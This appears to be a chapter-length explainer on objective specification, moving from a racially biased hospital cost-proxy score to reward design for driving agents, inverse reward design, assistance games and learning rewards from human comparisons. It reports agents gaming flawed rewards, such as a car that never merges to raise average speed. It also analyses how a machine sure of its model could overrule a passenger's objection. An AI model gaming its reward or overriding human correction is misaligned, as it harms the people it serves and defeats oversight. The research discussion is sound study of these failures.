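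An illness costs an insurer money only when somebody treats it. A patient who can't get time off work, lives far from a clinic or distrusts doctors will have smaller bills than an equally sick patient who goes to every appointment. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

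Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. The researchers point to poverty, which makes care harder to reach, and to the way doctors and Black patients interact. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. They don't work out how much each cause contributes.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

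Suppose an insurer covers two groups of patients. Group A gets all the care it needs, which costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition. Group B is just as sick but gets fewer referrals, so its care costs $1,500 a year per condition. A model predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000.

| Chronic conditions | Group A, predicted and actual cost | Group B, predicted and actual cost |
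|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 (accepted) | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 (accepted) | $6,000 (accepted) |

A patient in group A qualifies with three conditions, while a patient in group B needs four. The model still predicts costs with zero error in both groups, so it passes every test that compares predictions with costs, even when each group is tested separately. Someone has to count the patients' conditions to find the fault. More data can't improve the model because there is no error left to remove. Leaving group membership out of the inputs doesn't help either, because last year's diagnoses and bills together reveal who gets less care.

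### What the hospital's records showed

The real data followed the same pattern. The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. The hospital scored patients every year, which gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. It automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them if they scored above the 55th.

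Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year that the score was supposed to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Counting diagnoses misses illness in patients who don't seek care, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

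The score looked fair when compared with patients' costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A head count would also have been reassuring, because Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and were already over-represented above the automatic threshold, at 17.7%.

The researchers ran a simulation to see what the group would look like without the gap in health. They took a White patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally healthy, which raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

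The simulation that produced the 46.5% used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which no algorithm can know in advance, so the figure doesn't show what a better algorithm would achieve. The researchers' next experiment gives a more realistic estimate.

### The same data with other targets

They trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained on a random two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

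| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected group's share of total spending fell by about a quarter, its share of chronic illness rose by about 40%, and its share of avoidable costs stayed almost the same.

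A hospital that cares mainly about money would have had good reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management works mostly by preventing the crises that put patients in hospital, and that it raises spending on things like primary care. Switching to avoidable cost would by itself have raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, made a similar comparison using synthetic records that the original researchers had released in place of the confidential ones. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the recorded number. Overall, the predicted average was 1.35 and the recorded average was 1.36. But for the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions, the score predicted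 an average of 4.3 conditions, compared with 7.7 in the records. Overestimates for healthier patients offset this underestimate in the overall average.

They also trained two regression models that differed only in their target. The cost model underestimated Black patients' conditions by about 0.60 more than White patients', and the health model by 0.13 more, so changing the target removed most of the gap. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a comparison by race would have missed. These figures describe synthetic records, so the sizes may differ for real patients, but the direction matches the 2019 result.

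### Would doctors' preferences have helped?

The hospital already had preference data of a sort, because doctors decided which of the referred patients to enrol. They could see each patient's records and might have corrected the score. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and Obermeyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9% and nearly doubled enrolled patients' share of all active chronic conditions, from 3.3% to 6.4%.

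A model trained to imitate these decisions would probably have reproduced most of the original fault. As with the radiologists, the decisions are also poor evidence of what the doctors valued, because the algorithm determined which patients they were prompted to consider, and enrolment depended on eligibility rules and where a patient's doctor practised.

Asking doctors to compare two written case histories, without showing them the score, might work better. But a history drawn from past treatment will leave out illness that nobody treated, so even a careful doctor can't take that illness into account.

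Preference comparisons could help refine the replacement target. A plain count gives heart failure and an underactive thyroid one point each, though few doctors would consider them equally serious. Designers could learn better weights from doctors' or patients' answers. But correcting the main error didn't require preference data. Once the old target had been checked against health, researchers could write a better objective using the hospital's existing records, without changing the training method.

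### What the vendor and later researchers did

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer to try a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They said the goal was to include such improvements in a future version of the product.

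The company was more defensive in public. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its Optum division. New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In a statement, the company said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was correct, but the complaint was about using cost to measure need.

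Since then, researchers have looked for ways to catch a bad target before anyone deploys the system. The simplest is a checklist, such as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022), which includes an item on whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a statistical measure for comparing possible targets. It reports that when the measure was used to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to examine the model's inputs, which also matter when the target is biased. For instance, past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects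 who gets care.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a more general test. The developer names an outcome the algorithm should not predict and one or more acceptable outcomes. The test recalibrates the algorithm's output for each outcome and compares the losses. The algorithm passes only if there is good statistical evidence that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one. In an example about university admissions, the algorithm passed when the forbidden outcome was gender, but not when it was race. Coston argues that a developer who can't establish validity should reconsider what the algorithm predicts instead of adding a fairness penalty to the loss.

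Someone could have run this test on the hospital score, with high cost as the forbidden outcome and serious illness as the acceptable one. A model built to predict cost would probably have failed. But the tester would have needed to suspect cost already and have a separate measure of illness. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method. An audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome, and theirs worked only because a better measure was available.

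### What the law requires

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the case to show how a lawful system can still be wrong, and notes that the algorithm broke no regulator's rule. The US Department of Health and Human Services later covered such tools more directly in its 2024 rule against discrimination in health programmes (Federal Register, 2024), which has a section on tools that support decisions about patient care. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations under the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI and similar tools. A court struck down other parts of the rule in October 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

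In July 2026, HHS (2026) narrowed a separate protection by announcing the end of "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Those regulations had prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect as well as a discriminatory purpose. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, reports that the change took effect immediately and without a period for public comment. The distinction between effect and purpose matters for a score like this one, because it excluded race from its inputs and Obermeyer and colleagues considered its bias inadvertent.

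## Self-driving cars: reward functions written by engineers

The hospital score went wrong because it predicted one convenient quantity, whereas a driving reward has to combine many quantities in different units. On a good drive, the car reaches its destination, takes little time and fuel, obeys the law, doesn't frighten the passengers and doesn't hit anyone. An engineer who trains a car by reinforcement learning has to turn all of this into a single number for each moment of driving.

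In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined the numbers researchers chose for their reward functions. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. The survey covers published research, so it provides little evidence about the software in commercial robotaxis.

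One of the ten rewards comes from the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA. Knox and colleagues list the car's reward at each step as the sum of five terms.

| What changes during the step | Points |
|---|---|
| Each metre of progress along the route | +1 |
| Each km/h of speed gained (or lost) | +0.05 (or −0.05) |
| Collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 for the full scale |
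| Share of the car that moves onto the pavement | −2 for the whole car |
| Share of the car that moves into the other lane | −2 for the whole car |

The worst possible damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains with 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway collects about 500 points, while a parked car collects none. A complete trip scores best, because a crash ends the episode and the car misses the remaining 500 points. But setting off always scores better than staying parked, however likely a crash is.

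### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for faults like this, most of which an engineer can run before training anything. They treat failing any of the first five checks in the table as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the other three as a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Driving papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a style of driving instead of its results, with no safeguard | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, 2 more arguably |
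| Preference order | A higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than parking at a crash rate people would reject | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained cars behave badly because it pays | One acknowledged case, not catastrophic |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same result | No count |
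| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjust the reward until the agent does well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

Some of these counts depend on judgement. Knox and colleagues call the search for missing attributes highly subjective, because there is no agreed list of what a driving reward should contain.

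Even an attribute that everyone would include, such as progress towards the destination, can be hard to write down. If a car earns points in proportion to the distance it covers towards the destination, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second service, as would most passengers.

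### Reward shaping

An untrained car almost never reaches its destination, so engineers add points for things that good drivers usually do, which is called shaping. The surveyed papers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping their distance and steering straight. One penalised every lane change, which gives a car a reason to stay beside a driver who is swerving. Researchers who used a racing game reported that their cars didn't take the best path, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

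Such hints can speed up learning, and Knox and colleagues accept them if the designer keeps them separate from the real objective. None of the eight closely studied papers that clearly used shaping kept them separate or discussed whether the hints changed which policy was best.

A safe method has existed since Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising that state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its normal reward plus

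F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states between the start and end of a trip cancel. If every possible ending has a potential of zero, the hints add the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every trip's total reward, so they can't change which policy is best.

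If the potential is the number of kilometres the car has covered towards its destination, and γ is 1, the car gains a point for each kilometre towards the destination and loses one for each kilometre away from it, so driving in circles earns no net points. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because it received points for moving towards its goal and lost none for moving away.

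The condition about endings is easy to overlook. It requires the final step to take back all the points the car has collected as hints. A car that crashes after three kilometres loses its three points, and one that arrives after five kilometres loses its five and keeps only the real reward for arriving. In the CARLA reward, the distance points work much like this potential, except that the car keeps them after a crash, so crashing halfway scores better than staying parked.

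Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any hint without this form can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to hints of the wrong form.

### How much risk a reward accepts

To check how the reward functions ranked outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers they studied closely gave enough information to calculate both scores, and in seven of those nine, the crash scored higher.

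A reward can put these two outcomes in the right order and still accept far too much risk. Suppose an engineer gives 10 points for arriving, −20 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If the chance of a crash is q, the expected score for setting off is

10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q,

which is above zero whenever q is below 1/3. A car that crashes on three trips out of ten would still score better by driving than by staying parked.

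The engineer finds the penalty C for a given tolerance by setting the two options equal, so that 10(1 − q) = Cq. A tolerance of 1 in 100 needs a penalty of 990 points. A tolerance of 1 in a million needs 9,999,990, or about half a million times the original 20.

That number seems less absurd next to a reward of 10 if both are in dollars. Knox and colleagues suggest writing the whole reward in a currency, which would remove the need to invent weights for each attribute. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 to the passenger and the crash is fatal, the penalty for a 1-in-a-million tolerance is close to the department's figure. Economists estimate such values partly from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk, so a reward written this way would contain a number learned from people's choices.

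Knox and colleagues ran the same calculation on the published rewards and converted the results to kilometres per crash. They took the number of successful trips per crash, added half a trip for the one that ended in the crash, and multiplied the sum by the length of a trip. At 10 kilometres a trip, the invented reward above breaks even at (2 + 0.5) × 10 = 25 kilometres per crash. They compared the results with police-reported crash rates for American drivers and with a rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose risk they put at 37 times that of a sober one.

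Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed more often than the drunk teenager could still score better by driving than by staying parked. The strictest reward came from a study of driving through crowds. It subtracted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second and one point for each second of delay, so a collision at a walking pace of 2 metres per second counted as much as 75 minutes of delay. Even under this reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager would have scored better by driving.

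These figures show that no one could have relied on the rewards to tell when a car was too dangerous to use. The trained cars may have crashed less often than the figures might imply, because fewer crashes still meant a higher score. One of the nine also came from the racing game, to which road-safety standards hardly apply.

An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a crash penalty of ten million it may learn never to move. An engineer might defend a small penalty for this reason. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Training should still end with the true penalty, because the acceptable risk on a real road doesn't depend on how far training has progressed.

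The checks also rely on comparisons, since "parked is better than crashed" is a preference. An engineer can therefore use people's preferences to test a written reward without learning the reward from them. Most of the checks also work on learned rewards. Knox and colleagues consider this useful because they see no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward when nobody knows the right one.

### Experts in a small grid world

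All eight research groups that described their process had settled on a reward by trial and error. They chose some weights, trained a car, watched what it did and adjusted the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They then tested the method's effects.

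Their test was a game called Hungry Thirsty, played on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The obvious choice is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, which matches the objective exactly.

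Thirty people each spent an hour choosing a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, but these "experts" included seven advanced undergraduates as well as 17 PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher. Every available algorithm could learn from the obvious reward, yet 97% of participants added hints.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour. But the participants had to write a reward that worked for any layout, and 53% of them failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

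One submission gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry, even though the values look like sensible grades for how well the agent is doing. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats gets 0.5 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that leaves the water has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before getting thirsty again, and it then has to walk back for very little extra reward. The participant submitted this reward despite having said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

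Most participants (83%) graded the four conditions from best to worst in this way. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time, although the algorithm maximises the total.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their reward, meaning that they tuned it to one algorithm at the expense of others. That is 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. The researchers counted a submitted reward as overfitted if, with any of three standard algorithms, a reward the participant had abandoned produced 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 games. This threshold is low, at four steps per game out of 200, and testing three algorithms gave each reward three chances to be counted as overfitted. Some differences were still large. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the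 algorithms for a reward that scored 1,031.

The stronger evidence for overfitting comes from experiments without people. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the real objective. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Good performance in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a reward will work well with other settings. When they compared four algorithms on a smaller set of rewards, only two agreed on which reward was best, and both favored the obvious one with no hints.

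### Can non-experts do it?

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI, to specify what a robot should do. Each person watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, stacking blocks or driving a passenger. They then had to produce that behaviour in two ways, by listing the facts that should be true at the end (a goal) and by giving points for actions in particular situations (a reward).

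In the main study, 15 people completed three tasks each. They got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals. Most of the wrong goals included a fact that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. When five new people saw videos that showed which facts stopped being true, they got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In a third version, both figures were 67%. People seem to write rewards about as accurately as goals, though rewards took them nearly twice as long (149 seconds against 82) and most preferred goals.

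The test was much easier than the one for experts, so the two results don't contradict each other. A reward counted as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in one video. The robots' actions had no random effects, and the robots couldn't get stuck in a loop, which is how the Hungry Thirsty rewards went wrong. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary for these reasons. Together, the two studies suggest that people can describe behaviour they have just seen but have more trouble writing a rule for situations they haven't seen.

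Having a language model draft the reward may not avoid this problem. Rani and colleagues point out that the model would still have to translate a user's words into an objective, and that the words may not contain enough information. For example, "keep the agent fed" doesn't specify how much time the agent may spend at the water. An engineer could run the checks above on the model's draft too.

### Wrong rewards and stronger agents

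A flawed reward may do little harm while the agent is too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by giving agents of different strengths the same flawed reward. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and an Atari video game. For each simulation they wrote a "true" reward and at least one flawed substitute, for a total of nine substitutes. They trained agents on the substitutes and scored them on the true reward. They made the agents stronger mainly by using larger neural networks, though the networks were tiny by today's standards.

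In the best-known example, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The true objective is a short average journey time, but the reward function measures average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose nine cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and a tenth is waiting to merge. If the tenth keeps waiting, the average speed is 180/10 = 18. If it merges and everyone travels at 17, the average is 17. Waiting therefore earns a higher reward, even though the tenth car never completes its journey.

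True reward fell as the agents got stronger for five of the nine substitutes. In four of those cases it fell abruptly, and the agents' behaviour clearly changed at a certain network size. An engineer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. In most cases the substitutes were positively correlated with the true reward, even for trained agents, so they were not obviously bad.

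Whether one of the five cases is a failure depends on whose objective counts as true. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which they were rewarded for, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the true objective to be the lowest expected cost for a patient who is short of money. Many patients would call it a success, but the traffic case is much harder to defend.

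They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every method did little better than chance on at least one task.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

The agents described so far treated the written reward as the complete truth about what their designers wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot can instead treat it as evidence.

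*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will travel over grass and dirt. She wants it to reach its target quickly and keep off the grass. She doesn't think about lava, so her reward gives it no penalty. When the robot meets lava in the real world, it goes straight through because that is the shortest path. The paper's conference summary has a driving version, in which a car goes too fast on snowy roads that its designer hadn't considered.

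Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let v be the weights she wrote, w the weights she really wants, and M the training environment. Let φ(v) be the features of the robot's average path in M when it follows v, such as the number of steps and the number of squares of grass and lava. The true value of that behaviour is w·φ(v), the sum of each feature multiplied by its true weight. The probability that she writes v is then

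P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

where β stands for how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

The training environment has no lava, so the robot's path crosses none whatever reward Alice writes. The formula therefore always multiplies the true weight on lava by zero, and her reward provides no information about that weight. If the robot began by treating −20, 0 and +20 as equally likely weights for lava, it still treats them as equally likely after training. It has learned a good deal about grass, because a different weight on grass would have changed its path in training.

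The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step and can take either a six-step path that crosses two squares of lava or a ten-step path around them.

| True weight on lava | Score through the lava | Score around it |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −46 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +20 | +34 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward still walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the path with the best worst case. Here that is the path around the lava, which has a worst case of −10, compared with −46 for the path through it.

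In their simulations, the training maps had only dirt and grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, and those that used inverse reward design with cautious planning mostly avoided it. The method also helped in a harder version, in which the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains. The literal robots went wrong when the classifier misclassified lava as the target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that explained paths planned on the classifier's labels.

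Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot, which avoids everything its designer didn't mention, will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that the robot will eventually have to ask about such cases. Their method also requires the true reward to be among the candidates the robot considers, and they assume that designers' mistakes are random rather than biased in one direction.

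Booth and colleagues see their grid-world study as support for inverse reward design because so many rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in others. The method is based on the assumption that designers write rewards like these. But most participants made the same mistake, grading each condition without considering the total. A robot that assumes errors are random would misread a designer who does this, at least if she had a difficult layout in mind when she wrote the reward.

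### One reward for each environment

If a written reward is only evidence, a designer can write a separate one for each training environment and let the robot combine them, instead of having to find one that works everywhere. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) developed this idea in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* because tuning a single reward is frustrating. A change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room often breaks it in another.

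If the designer writes v₁ to v_N for environments M₁ to M_N, the robot's belief becomes

P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N).

Each factor is the formula for a single environment, and multiplying them assumes that the designer writes each reward without regard to the others. For example, she might write one reward that specifies how far to stay from vases in a room with a vase but no people, and another that specifies how far to stay from people in a room with a person but no vase. The product is larger for true rewards that would explain both.

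Ratner and colleagues compared designing a reward separately for each environment with designing one reward for all of them together, using a grid world and a robot arm moving near a person and fragile objects. In the grid world, 30 people recruited online tried both methods, adjusting sliders for five environments. Across the two tests, designing separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in environments the designers hadn't seen. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and the two methods did about equally well when every environment contained most of them.

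The grid-world participants saw the path the robot should take and only had to find numbers that produced it. The experiment therefore shows that dividing the work helps people express an objective they already know. Someone who doesn't know how much delay to accept to prevent a crash would still have to work that out.

### Machines that are uncertain of their objective

Stuart Russell, who worked on both the 1999 shaping result and inverse reward design, argues more broadly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should never take any objective as final. In his view, it should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and treat everything people do as information about those preferences, including the rewards they write, the orders they give and their attempts to switch it off. Researchers formalise this as an *assistance game*, in which a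 person and a machine receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

The main attraction of making a machine uncertain about what people want is that it then has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose a car estimates that a detour has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to its passenger and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Taking the detour without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and not taking it is worth 0. Asking first is best if the passenger knows whether the detour is bad and rejects it when it is, because the expected value is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

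The main objection is that the car has this reason to ask only while it is uncertain. Once it is sure that the detour is worth +10, asking can't improve on 10. If the passenger rejects good detours 5% of the time, asking is worth only 9.5, and the car does better by ignoring him. That is harmless if the car is right, but a car with a wrong model of its passenger can become just as sure that a detour is worth +10 when it is really worth −20. It will then overrule him when his objection matters most.

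A machine can only doubt what it can represent, which weakens the possible defence that a well-designed machine should keep some doubt about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its colour and assumes that reward is a weighted sum of red, green and blue. Probably no choice of weights comes close to what Alice wants, so the robot could study her behaviour for years and grow more confident in a wrong answer. A designer still has to write down the set of rewards that the machine considers possible, and can leave something out of that too.

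## Simulated robots and Atari games: rewards learned from comparisons

The engineers in the driving studies could write a first draft of their reward, but for some tasks even that is hard. Most people can recognise a good backflip, yet few could write a formula for one using the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and trained the agent on a reward estimated from their answers.

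Researchers had already been learning rewards from comparisons for years, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method work with large neural networks, and most later research on learning from comparisons builds on their version.

### The training loop

The method uses two neural networks. One is the agent's policy, and the other is a *reward model*, which assigns a number to each moment of the agent's behaviour. Training repeats five steps, which run in parallel:

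1. The agent acts in the game or simulation, at first at random.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell". The software discards the last kind of answer.
3. The software adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers it has stored.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the total reward that the reward model assigns.
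5. The software picks new pairs of clips from the agent's latest behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They also asked for fewer answers as training went on. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained agent, and the rate of questions halved over the first two million steps.

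The researchers removed clues about the task that did not come from human feedback. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped ending robotics episodes when the robot fell over, because an early ending can itself teach an agent that falling is important.

People still wrote part of the objective, as instructions to the raters. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, raters were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. Someone at OpenAI or DeepMind had to choose that order, as an engineer would when writing a reward.

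### Fitting the reward model

The reward model scores each moment in a clip, and the sum of these scores is the clip's score. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores of two clips, A and B, into P(A over B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A.

The training loss is the log loss on people's answers, summed over all the stored pairs:

L = −Σ [μ_A ln P(A over B) + μ_B ln P(B over A)].

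If the person preferred A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If she preferred B, the values are swapped. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose the reward model scores the three moments of clip A at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and those of clip B at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The totals are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that she prefers A is 0.73. The loss for this pair is 0.31 if she prefers A, 1.31 if she prefers B, and 0.81 if she calls it a tie. If she prefers B, training lowers the scores of the moments in A and raises those in B. She doesn't say which moments determined her choice, so the model needs many overlapping examples to separate the good moments from the bad ones.

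Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. This turns each probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. Under the original formula, a wrong answer about two clips whose totals differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss. With the change, no single answer can add more than −ln 0.05, or about 3.

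### What the learned rewards achieved

The researchers tested the method mainly on tasks that already had a written reward. They hid this reward from the agent and used it afterwards to measure performance. A program also used it to generate synthetic answers by always picking the clip with the higher reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the built-in reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than with the built-in reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it gave points to behaviour that usually comes before success. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked much better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips of the robot standing upright. The human results are less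 certain than the synthetic ones because they come from a single run per task, and on two tasks one of the researchers made the comparisons.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each.

| Game | Compared with training on the game's own score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with 3,300 synthetic answers |
| Enduro | Better with human answers, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car |
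| Seaquest | Close in the end with synthetic answers, but slower |
| Q*bert | Close in the end with synthetic answers; with human answers, the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement with synthetic answers, but never equal |

In their DeepMind blog post *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the method "failed to work at all" on Q*bert and Breakout. That seems too harsh for Breakout, since the paper reports scores of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

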